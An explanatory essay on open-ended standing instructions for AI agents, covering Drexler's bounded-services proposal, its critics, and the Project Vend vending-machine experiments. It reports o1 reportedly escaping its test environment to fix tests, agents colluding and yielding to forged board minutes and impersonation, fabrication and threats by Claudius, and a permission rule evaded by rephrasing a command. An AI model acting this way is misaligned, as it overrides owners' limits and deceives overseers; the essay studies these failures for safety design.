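# Open-ended standing instructions and the limits on AI agents

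## What makes an AI service bounded, and what a standing instruction removes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as sending an email, editing a file or ordering goods. The person or organisation on whose behalf it acts is its principal. A principal may give an agent one task and collect the result, or give it a standing instruction, which stays in force and leads to further action without a fresh request each time. Examples of standing instructions are "watch the inbox", "run this business" and "maximize returns". A goal is open-ended when no state of the world counts as having finished it. Maximizing returns is open-ended and, unlike watching an inbox, doesn't come in rounds that end.

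### Bounded services, genies and sovereigns

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His favourite example is machine translation, where the system translates a sentence and has no goal beyond that. It may know a lot of history and chemistry, because such knowledge improves translations, but this doesn't expand its task. Boundedness is therefore a property of the task and doesn't limit how capable the system is. A system that provides a bounded service can also be an agent. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler counted self-driving cars as agents, since they plan and make decisions, and also as service providers.

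The definition limits an agent's scope (what it may do), its duration (for how long), and its resources (how much money, computing or access it may use). Even a narrow scope can't replace the other limits. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a program with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. The scope is a single game, but "best possible" sets no limit on resources.

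Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, distinguishes bounded tasks from open-ended goals in terms of effort. Let $V(e)$ be the degree of success achieved with effort $e$. For a bounded task, $V$ stops rising at some finite $e^*$, and any further effort is wasted. For an open-ended goal, $V$ never stops rising as $e$ increases, so there is always some reason to do more.

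The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which concerns hypothetical machines far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts on its own to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. Despite the name, a sovereign need not rule anything; the guide's example is an AI that works in an office and doesn't take over the world.

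Arbital treats "genie" as another name for an AI that does limited tasks, but a genie only loosely matches Drexler's service. A genie is defined by waiting for its next command, and one told to "run the shop" would never get to wait. The command therefore matters as much as the type of machine. *Superintelligence 15* points out that genies also need somebody present to give the instructions and consent to the plans. That can be slow, perhaps too slow for closely supervised systems to compete with more autonomous ones.

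### How a program that answers prompts comes to act continuously

On its own, a language model takes in text, produces a reply and stops. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) describes a pure case of this, a type of agent with no memory, for which every request is an isolated event. Such a system can't run anything, because it does nothing until somebody asks. Developers change that by wrapping fairly ordinary software around the model.

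AI agents begin with tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, say for a web search or a bank transfer, and the surrounding program executes it. The program then feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step, in a loop. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes this cycle as inspecting the current state, acting, verifying the outcome, updating, and repeating. One request from a person can now set off hundreds of actions, and the model determines when to stop. AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, made the idea famous by running OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop that generated its own next tasks from a user's goal.

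Even so, such a loop usually ends when the model judges the job done, and the program then sits idle until the next request. A timer removes that pause. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own machine and, according to the guide Agentic AI, launched in late January 2026. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw prompts the model without anyone typing a request, instructing it to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short all-clear, which the program discards. If the checklist file doesn't exist, the run still goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

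The agent also needs memory, since a model retains nothing between sessions unless the software supplies it again. OpenClaw keeps notes and instructions in plain text files and loads a set of them at the start of every session. *Standing orders*, OpenClaw's documentation page on long-term instructions, advises owners to put everything in a file and not to count on the agent remembering what they said in conversation. An owner can therefore write an instruction once and have it shape the agent's behaviour months later.

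That leaves access to accounts. A credential is a digital token or key that proves an agent may use an account or service. With the right credentials, an agent can write to suppliers from the shop's email address and pay them from its bank account. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*, a legal commentary, attributes much of the recent improvement in personal agents to wider access of this kind. It compares the result to a trustee, whose duty is continuous and doesn't depend on receiving instructions. A fixed budget runs down, but an agent that sells things can add to its budget and so pay for its own continued operation.

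### The same agent under two instructions

Suppose the owner of a small grocery shop has an agent with a loop, a half-hourly timer, memory files, a login for the supplier's ordering site, email and a debit card. She types "draft this week's order for the shop". Another owner with an identical agent types "run the shop".

| | "Draft this week's order for the shop" | "Run the shop" |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One list of goods and quantities | Anything that affects the shop: stock, prices, staff, advertising, the lease |
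| Duration | Minutes | No end date |
| Resources | Stock records, a price list, a little computing | The debit card, plus whatever the shop earns |
| Stopping condition | The draft reaches the owner | None |
| Trigger for the next action | The owner's next request | The timer, a customer's email, the agent's own notes |

The agent with the drafting job reads the stock count, compares it with recent sales, writes the list and sends it. Half an hour later the timer fires. The agent has no work left, so it returns the all-clear, and it does the same each time the timer fires until the owner asks for something else.

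The agent across town has the same model, tools and timer, and may well begin with the same draft order. It then places the order, because a draft alone doesn't keep the shop open. When its timer fires, it checks whether anything needs attention, and in a shop something nearly always does. The milk has sold out, a rival has cut its prices, or a supplier is offering credit. The owner could have assigned any of these as a bounded task, but under the standing instruction the agent chooses its own tasks and looks for another each time it finishes one.

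### Long tasks, recurring tasks and open-ended goals

Running time is a poor guide to whether a goal is open-ended. An agent translating a thirty-volume encyclopedia might work for weeks and take many thousands of steps, but the task ends when the last page is translated. The principal can estimate the resources needed beforehand and check the result afterwards, much as she could if the agent were translating a single letter.

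A recurring task may have no set end, but its content stays fixed. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Nous Research's documentation for a timer in its Hermes agent, gives the example of an instruction to check a software deployment every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. The checks could continue for years, but each is a small bounded service, and the principal knows today what the agent will be doing in round 5,000. She can also cap the rate of spending even though she can't state the total. In one of OpenClaw's examples, an agent sorts the owner's inbox at eight o'clock every weekday with a 300-second limit, so it works at most 25 minutes a week.

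The instruction "run the shop" has no end point and no fixed content. Adding a date changes this only partly. An agent told to "maximize the shop's profit until 31 December" will stop that day only because its time has run out, and on 30 December it has as much reason to look for another sale as it had at the start. Drexler saw enormous risks in autonomous corporations that maximize profit without constraint.

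A recurring task has fixed content only while someone other than the agent writes its checklist, so it can become open-ended even if its schedule stays the same. OpenClaw's agent can edit its own checklist if the user asks, and the documentation suggests a line that owners can add to the timer's prompt telling the agent to replace the list when it is out of date. With that line, the agent still starts every half hour, but the owner can no longer predict what it will be doing next month.

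### Limits in words and limits in software

The agent that drafts orders also holds the debit card. It leaves the card unused because drafting an order doesn't require it, which is weak protection. The owner could add an instruction, "never spend more than £200 without asking me", or give the agent a card with only £200 on it. The instruction depends on the model having it in view, reading it as she meant it and complying on every one of several hundred runs, whereas the card limits spending even when the model gets it wrong. The card is an example of an enforced limit, which something outside the model applies, such as a bank, a server or the computer's operating system.

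Agent developers make the same distinction. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. According to the third-party guide claw-stack, a tool that an OpenClaw owner has denied in the settings stays denied whatever the instruction file contains. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce the matter to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask, and recommend that the operating system enforce the answer to the first, so that the limit holds even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing.

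By this test, much of what looks like control is only wording. Each program in OpenClaw's *Standing orders* has a scope, triggers, approval gates (actions that need a person's sign-off) and escalation rules (when to stop and ask). One financial example requires an immediate alert for any single item above $500. Even this specific rule is only text in a file that the model reads. Some arrangements fall in between. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a supervisor agent can order the main agent to halt. This check comes from outside the main agent, but it depends on another agent noticing the problem.

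Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. A bank can total an agent's spending, and a server can reject a credential that the owner set to expire on Friday. Limits on scope are harder to enforce. Software can block a tool outright, but a bank can't tell whether a new freezer belongs in "this week's order". Even a block can miss cases: if a user of Claude Code forbids commands that begin with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, the rule won't catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. For restrictions that must hold, Anthropic points users to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits access to files and the network however the model phrases a command.

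Somebody can always change an enforced limit. The owner who loaded £200 onto the card can load £2,000. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which can save a permanent rule for that project. But Anthropic also lets organisations lock the settings so that their own developers can't turn the permission prompts off altogether. OpenClaw advises owners to start with narrow authority and expand it "as trust builds". In its social media example, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. This is sensible advice, but the limits in force on the first day may be a poor guide to those in force a year later. Can designers set limits on AI agents that last, or will principals, who want the work done and have to deal with every interruption, loosen them?

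## Drexler's proposal for bounded AI services and the objections to it

Drexler thought that designers could keep AI bounded, largely because principals would have little reason to want anything else. He wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published it in January 2019. Most writers on very advanced AI at the time, including Bostrom, imagined a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a human's that would improve its own design and pursue goals in the world. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of bounded services, which he called comprehensive AI services, could do anything useful that an AGI agent could do.

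### From research tasks to general capability

Drexler argues that developing AI involves separate jobs, such as devising training methods, collecting data, comparing designs and testing the results, and that none of them requires a system that can do all the others. If AI can gradually automate every human task, he reasons, it can automate these too. Researchers were already using software to search for better neural networks, the trained mathematical models behind modern AI. Improvements to tools across the industry could therefore speed up AI progress, perhaps enormously, without any program rewriting itself.

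He also separates a product from the system that develops it. A translation service doesn't need the machinery for developing AI. Makers of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet, train and test a new version centrally, and then install it in the cars, so a car on the road doesn't have to learn. This helps with control because engineers can test a fixed product far more thoroughly than one that keeps changing itself.

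The collection of services becomes general because it includes services that develop new ones. When someone requests a task that no existing system can do, some services interpret the request and ask clarifying questions, while others build a new system, test it and monitor it in use. Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new abilities. By that definition, a collection that can always develop the missing service would be generally intelligent, even if no single service could do much outside its own job.

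Something has to pick the right service for each task, and here Drexler borrows a common technique from machine learning. A network can represent a sentence, a picture or a product as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar things get similar vectors. Developers could do the same for tasks and services. Given a task vector $q$ and a service vector $k$, the software computes

$$\text{similarity}(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

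which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and is close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. The task goes to the service with the highest score or, if nothing scores well, to a service that builds new ones. Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But it finds a provider for a task that somebody has already defined. It is much less clear how it would turn "make the shop do better" into a list of jobs.

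Drexler relies on human organisations for that part, most clearly in his discussion of cancer research. He is responding to a story in which a machine told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps test subjects because its goal doesn't rule out either. He points out that nobody does biomedical research as one task. Some people develop laboratory techniques, others model cells, run trials, review proposals or allocate money, and patients, physicians and regulators all have a say. AI systems could take over the technical jobs one at a time without replacing this structure. People would still aim to cure cancer, but they wouldn't give any machine that instruction.

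Drexler's proposal includes agents as one product among others, and he expects developers to make plenty of stable agents with defined jobs. He denies that unlimited agents are necessary for progress or offer customers anything special, but he accepts that they may be developed. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that so many people want AGI that somebody will probably build it unless others actively prevent it.

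### How the limits would hold

In Drexler's proposal, the task determines the scope and duration of a system's work, and developers allot its resources. They decide what information the system receives, how much computing it may use, whether it keeps memory between jobs, and when to restore an earlier copy. Most of these limits are enforced, and they work even if nobody understands what happens inside the network.

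Drexler also argues that when developers penalize wasted computing and unwanted side effects in training, harder optimization removes whatever the task doesn't need, much as designing a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a load of passengers. A system trained this way for a short job would gain nothing from hoarding money or protecting its own existence, because those help only later.

*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, reports that OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Passing a test is about as bounded as a goal can be, yet access outside the exercise was still useful to the model. As with Minsky's chess program, the task needs separate limits on access.

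### What people would still decide

Drexler expects people to hand over fast decisions to AI systems. Nobody can react quickly enough to steer a defensive missile or trade shares in milliseconds, and a side that insisted on human control might lose. He argues that strategy is different because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what would count as success. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Leaders could choose among these, in seconds if they had to, or approve a plan in advance that includes very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

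An adviser that is good enough at persuasion can take over a decision without formally making it. Drexler's answer is to change how developers score advice. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that a client adopts plan $a$, and $E[V\mid a]$ the expected value of the outcome if she does. Ignoring what happens if she declines, an adviser that developers score on results is maximizing

$$P(a)\,E[V\mid a]$$

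and it can raise that figure by making $P(a)$ larger, for instance by playing down the risks. If developers score it on $E[V\mid a]$ alone, persuasion earns it nothing. Drexler concedes that competition may favour the wrong kind of adviser anyway, since people tend to buy advice that appeals to them.

Under Drexler's proposal, people still choose the aims, choose among the options and can revise a plan later. But the nuclear example shows how much one approval can cover. A plan to respond to any attack has no end date, and Drexler accepts that approved strategies could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. A principal who approves enough flexibility in advance has issued a standing instruction, and will rarely be asked to choose among options again.

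### Whether agents beat tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, predates Drexler's report and criticizes a stricter proposal, "tool AI". A tool AI, as the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky used the term, works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent also takes it. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs because they are worth more to their users and will be more intelligent.

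The economic case for removing people from a process is partly that they slow it down. If a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. A trader who causes half the delay in an automated trading system limits the speedup from improving the rest to a factor of two. People can also make results worse. In advanced chess, where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human errors, including misclicks, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Customers also mostly want the result; someone who asks for directions, for example, would usually rather just arrive.

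This argument is strong against tools in Karnofsky's sense but weaker against Drexler, whose services can take actions such as driving a car. A self-driving taxi's task ends when it delivers its passenger, so the company can replace the driver without giving the car an open-ended goal. Amdahl's law also matters little where people rarely make decisions. If a shop owner spends one hour a month on strategy, or 1/720 of a 30-day month, automating everything else could still speed up the business by as much as 720 times. Delegating strategy would still save her effort, however, and Drexler's reply about speed doesn't address that motive.

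On intelligence, Gwern argues that an agent can match any tool because it can always decline to act, and can do better wherever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when that is. One such action is choosing what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find a cut-off on a scale, such as the temperature at which a material fails. With random examples, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. If it can choose each example, it can keep halving the range and needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, the Go program, which first learned by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

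But Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include selecting which words in a sentence a network should weight most heavily and how long it should keep computing. A translation system can do both and still stop at the end of the sentence. Gwern and Drexler both cite a design in which a network sends each fragment of text to a few of its thousands of specialized subnetworks, which Drexler treats as division of labour and Gwern as another use of action.

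Drexler's separation of learning from performance deals with much of this. AlphaGo needed a vast number of games in training, but a user can now ask a program like it for a single move. The separation works less well for jobs whose important facts emerge only during the work. For example, nobody can learn centrally, in advance, what a particular shop's customers will buy next spring.

### Whether bounded pieces can do open-ended work

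Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several months of conversations with Drexler. He agreed with Drexler that services would probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he questioned how far the approach could go, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

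Ngo offered his own post as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would hold such an understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays. Developers could let the parts learn how to work together, which usually gives better results than a division designed by humans. But then nobody would know what each part was for, and Drexler's proposal needs every service to have a known task. Ngo remarked that without this requirement, even each lobe of the human brain could be called a service.

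He also expected that if many services needed the same abilities, developers would find it cheaper to build one system that had them all. Language models proved him right, and Drexler conceded much of this in a 2023 retrospective, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*. Drexler had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but a single model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He replied that general abilities can support a narrow role, because a company can train or instruct the model for one job.

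That reply preserves the bounded task but gives up one protection of specialized systems, which is that they can't do other jobs. The race car, for example, can't carry the passengers. A general model that drafts the week's grocery order could also renegotiate the lease, and only its instructions and its lack of access prevent it from doing so.

The most important objection for standing instructions concerns the system that combines the services. Ngo thought this system would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to run for arbitrarily long periods, since it would carry out and monitor complex plans. Developers now call such a system an orchestrator, an agent that splits a goal into tasks and assigns them to other agents or services. Skyfall's Steve-001, which coordinates many limited agents, is a working example. Limiting each helper doesn't limit what the whole system can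 do. If each helper may work for five minutes and spend £10, an orchestrator that starts a new helper every five minutes can spend £2,880 a day for as long as it runs, without any helper exceeding its limit.

Drexler's answer, as Ngo guessed, is to divide up the coordination too. By 2023 Drexler was calling this arrangement an open agency, in which proposing, choosing and executing plans are separate roles. In the grocery shop, one service might propose three ways to raise sales and another might look for flaws in them. The owner picks a delivery scheme and approves it for a month. Other services set it up and run it, then stop at the end of the month until she chooses again.

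The AI systems might collude, for example by agreeing to hide a plan's risks from the user. Drexler argued in 2019 that such collusion would be fragile, because any one of several AI critics could expose the deception. Developers can make collusion even harder by giving the critics different training and information and no memory of earlier rounds.

This is a plausible way to build an orchestrator with limits, and a month-long approval does bound the work. But the limits hold only while the owner chooses the plans. The architecture assigns her that role but doesn't prevent her from delegating it. If she tires of choosing and has another service pick the plans, the bounded services together become an open-ended agent.

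### The customer who only wants money

Ngo described how a company might end up with a single AI system that makes decisions and acts on them. Once the chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's implementation of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The separate systems then merge, quite possibly with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

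A reader who commented on Drexler's 2023 post conceded that services may well cover everything the productive economy requires. But the reader argued that an individual who wants more money would find enormous value in an agent that earns it in any way it can, with almost no supervision.

Dividing the job of earning money into tasks would leave the customer with decisions she hopes to avoid. She could buy market research, then a product design, then an advertising campaign, but she would have to decide after each whether to continue. Unlike someone who orders a translation, she often has no view on how to get what she wants. Any list of tasks she writes will leave out opportunities she hasn't thought of, whereas the instruction "earn money" covers them all.

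She does have a reason to keep some limits, since the agent could lose her money. A spending cap would limit her losses but may do little to protect anyone else. Drexler imagined a system with internet access and the goal of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make the price fall. The owner's cap would limit the size of the bet but would not protect the power grid.

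Drexler neither had nor claimed to have a design that would stop a customer from asking for a money-maximizing agent. In 2019 he wrote that such agents present "particularly difficult problems", and in 2023 he expected the dominant threat to come from people, through irresponsibility, power-seeking or malice. He proposed that societies defend themselves with the powerful AI services they would already have when dangerous agents appeared. They would also have far greater resources than any one agent. Ngo doubted that dangerous agents could be prevented altogether, because that would take global coordination, which people are generally bad at.

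Most of Drexler's better replies concern what engineers can build. They can automate research without a self-improving agent, assemble broad capability from parts, and separate the choice of a plan from its execution. But his claims that leaders will keep strategic decisions and that AGI agents offer no compelling value are predictions about what people will ask for. He defends them mainly by arguing that the bounded alternative works as well. That shows customers could do without open-ended agents, but not that they will. He seems to recognize this in his preface, where he describes the problem of what AI systems might choose to do as relatively tractable and points to the question of what humans might choose to do with them.

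### The predictions and the agents of 2025 and 2026

Gwern's economic prediction has held up best. Claude Code and OpenClaw both act as well as advise. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same explanation Gwern gave in 2016, that the laboratories are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. A user who picks Claude Code's "don't ask again" option gives up a little oversight to save effort.

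The prediction about learning was partly right. Language models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world, and Drexler noted in 2023 that this required far less trial and error than he had expected. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make models good at long, multi-step tasks. Learning by acting has contributed more to models' skill at acting than to their general knowledge. Gwern also counts imitating human text as reinforcement learning, but under that definition it is hard to see what could have proved the prediction wrong.

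Drexler wrongly predicted in 2019 that AI would consist of separate, specialized systems. His 2023 prediction that the most versatile services would interpret what people want and coordinate other models was more accurate. He also wrote in 2023 that general agents seemed likely despite their reduced value. His account of bounded work still describes a coding agent that fixes a fault and stops. But with a general model, the request and the access that comes with it set the boundary, and a customer can change those much more easily than she could redesign a specialized system.

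Ngo's forecast about chief executives is harder to judge. By 2026 companies had given agents a shop, a café and other small businesses to run, mostly as experiments. These cases confirm the reader's prediction that somebody would want an agent told to earn money. But they only test replacing a shop manager, and a large company's board risks much more by giving up control of its strategy.

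## The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office

The AI-run shop and café grew out of a much smaller business, a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had built a simulated vending business in early 2025 and wanted to try the idea on real customers. Andon's two founders explain in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they expected vandals to wreck a machine in a public place, so they pitched it to Anthropic, already a client. They adapted the simulation's code in about three days. The companies called the experiment Project Vend and nicknamed the agent Claudius. The agent ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the first phase lasted about a month.

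### The instruction and its limits

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company's account of that month, includes part of the agent's prompt. Anthropic told Claude that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" from wholesalers. This goal was open-ended, with no profit target or end date. The prompt included two limits on resources. Anthropic warned Claude that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, but left the starting sum blank in the published version. It also gave Claude the capacity of the machine and of the storeroom, which could hold about 30 of each product, and told it not to order "excessively" more. As written, both limits depended on the model respecting them.

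The scope was loose too, since Anthropic told Claudius that it needn't stick to office snacks. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also had an email tool that couldn't send real emails. Andon's staff played the wholesaler, without telling the agent, and stocked the fridge. The one firm limit was that Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself. It could quote any price and promise any product, but a person had to make the purchase.

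The AI shopkeeper behaved like an assistant and tried to fetch whatever the last customer wanted. Andon's founders had imagined an entrepreneur that would study sales figures and perhaps stock an unusual item once five people had asked for it.

### A month of discounts

One employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a craze for what Claudius called "specialty metal items". The agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

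Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it then let many other people use those discounts to lower the prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when staff made up nearly all its customers, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would abolish the codes, but under friendly pressure it was offering them again within days.

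The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and wouldn't explain how to make harmful substances, even though employees had tried from the start to get it to misbehave. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too quick to grant requests. That would explain why it refused harmful requests but gave discounts, which seem helpful and which its training hadn't taught it to treat as dangerous.

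On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. After a real Andon employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting in which security had explained the episode as a prank, and returned to normal. Anthropic never established the cause. A spending limit doesn't help with this kind of failure, but Claudius's email tool was a mock, so it couldn't take the dispute to a real supplier.

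### Promises and purchases

Andon soon had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) puts total sales above $14,000 and says that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. Agents gave discounts even after explicit instructions not to.

In one case an agent announced a "Happy Hour" during which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. Another customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit, so he held $49,000 of credit and had paid nothing. When somebody questioned the finances, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 against $40 in revenue. It asked Andon what to do and then cancelled orders.

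In another case, customers copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Slack had been showing the agent only names, so it couldn't tell the copied profile from the real one. Andon bought no laptops, because a human had to complete each purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a customer who pretended to have $1 million.

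The human check worked in these cases without relying on the agent's judgment. But it covered only purchases and outgoing messages, so it missed the Happy Hour promises, which had gone straight to customers on Slack. Andon also used other language models to check the agents' messages for misconduct. These oversight models reported problems to staff but didn't block anything. They received only short stretches of conversation, often too little to determine whether a statement was true.

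Andon Labs planned to keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand such tricks.

### A chief executive built on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, covers a second phase with better results. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gained a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything.

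Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures, which the company described as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy. When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt now required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes.

The most ambitious addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Andon's founders told Latent Space that they prompted it "super hard" to put profit first, because Claudius kept giving in to customers. Seymour Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. It also required Claudius to keep a margin of at least 50%, which means charging at least twice what an item cost, and to get its approval for every financial decision.

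Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved over 800 requests for lenient treatment of customers, about eight times as many as it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that these gave up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. The company thought the shop may have become profitable despite having Seymour Cash as chief executive.

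According to the founders, Seymour Cash, the chief executive, would begin by insisting on margins. Claudius would reply that this particular customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would approve an exception, and after enough messages the two agents held the same view. Some nights they carried on until morning, and the humans woke to long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Stronger prompting eventually stopped this.

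Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic acknowledges that they shared many blind spots. Drexler had proposed giving AI critics different training and different information so that they wouldn't go along with one another. Seymour Cash had a different job title and a sterner prompt, but this wasn't enough. A third agent, Clothius, did better at designing and selling branded merchandise, probably because it had its own work to do and didn't have to restrain another agent.

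### Onions and a security guard

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Both agents were ready to proceed, but Seymour Cash cancelled the deal after another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans this kind of contract.

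On another occasion, an employee reported seeing people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it backed down and said the chief executive would have had to approve the hire anyway.

In both cases the only safeguard was a well-informed person who happened to be reading Slack. The approval rule did not protect against the onion contract, because the agent that could refuse it was also drafting it. Customers interfered with the power to refuse as well. While Claudius was holding a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee, Mihir, persuaded it that he had been elected chief executive. Anthropic reports that the project's overseers had to take back control, while Andon's founders remember Mihir resigning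 the next day.

### Seventy journalists

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had mostly tired of tricking Claudius, so the company offered the vending machine to a newsroom. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial with a starting balance of $1,000. In the first version, which used Sonnet 3.7, the columnist Joanna Stern had to approve every purchase.

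Claudius was strict when it had only a handful of users, and it refused to order a PlayStation 5. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. A colleague cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. Claudius gave away a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine when they arrived, though Stern later returned the PlayStation. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

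These purchases went through even though a human had to approve them. The person approving purchases at Andon wanted the shop to work, while Stern was there to find out what the agent would do and so had much less reason to refuse. Human approval is a weaker limit when the principal giving it finds the agent's purchases entertaining or useful.

After a week, Andon switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It also loosened the spending limit so that Claudius could place orders of up to $80 on its own. Twelve orders of that size would use up nearly all of the starting balance. A cap on purchases also doesn't stop an agent from giving away stock it already has.

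For a while the new version turned down requests for price cuts. Then Long produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, the chief executive, that the minutes looked fabricated, and Seymour Cash rightly demanded confirmation from a board member. After more discussion with Claudius, Seymour Cash accepted the suspension anyway, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon suggested that the accumulated conversation had crowded out the agents' goals and rules. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer safeguards than the Claude that customers use.

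### Which limits held

| Limit | Kind | When it applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounts | Written rule | In use by August 2025 | Agents broke it, though better prompts later helped |
| Research price and delivery before quoting | Procedure set by the prompt | Phase two | More realistic quotes |
| Chief executive approves financial decisions | Written rule, applied by a second agent | Phase two | Fewer discounts, more refunds and credits |
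| A person completes each purchase | Enforced limit | Both office phases | Stopped the $5 MacBooks at an Andon site, but not the PlayStation at the Journal |
| Orders above $80 need approval | Spending limit | Journal, second version | Left prices uncontrolled |

The research procedure and the ban on discounts were both only written instructions, but the procedure seems to have worked much better. This may be because Claudius could follow it by looking something up, without disappointing a customer, and then knew the true cost when the haggling began.

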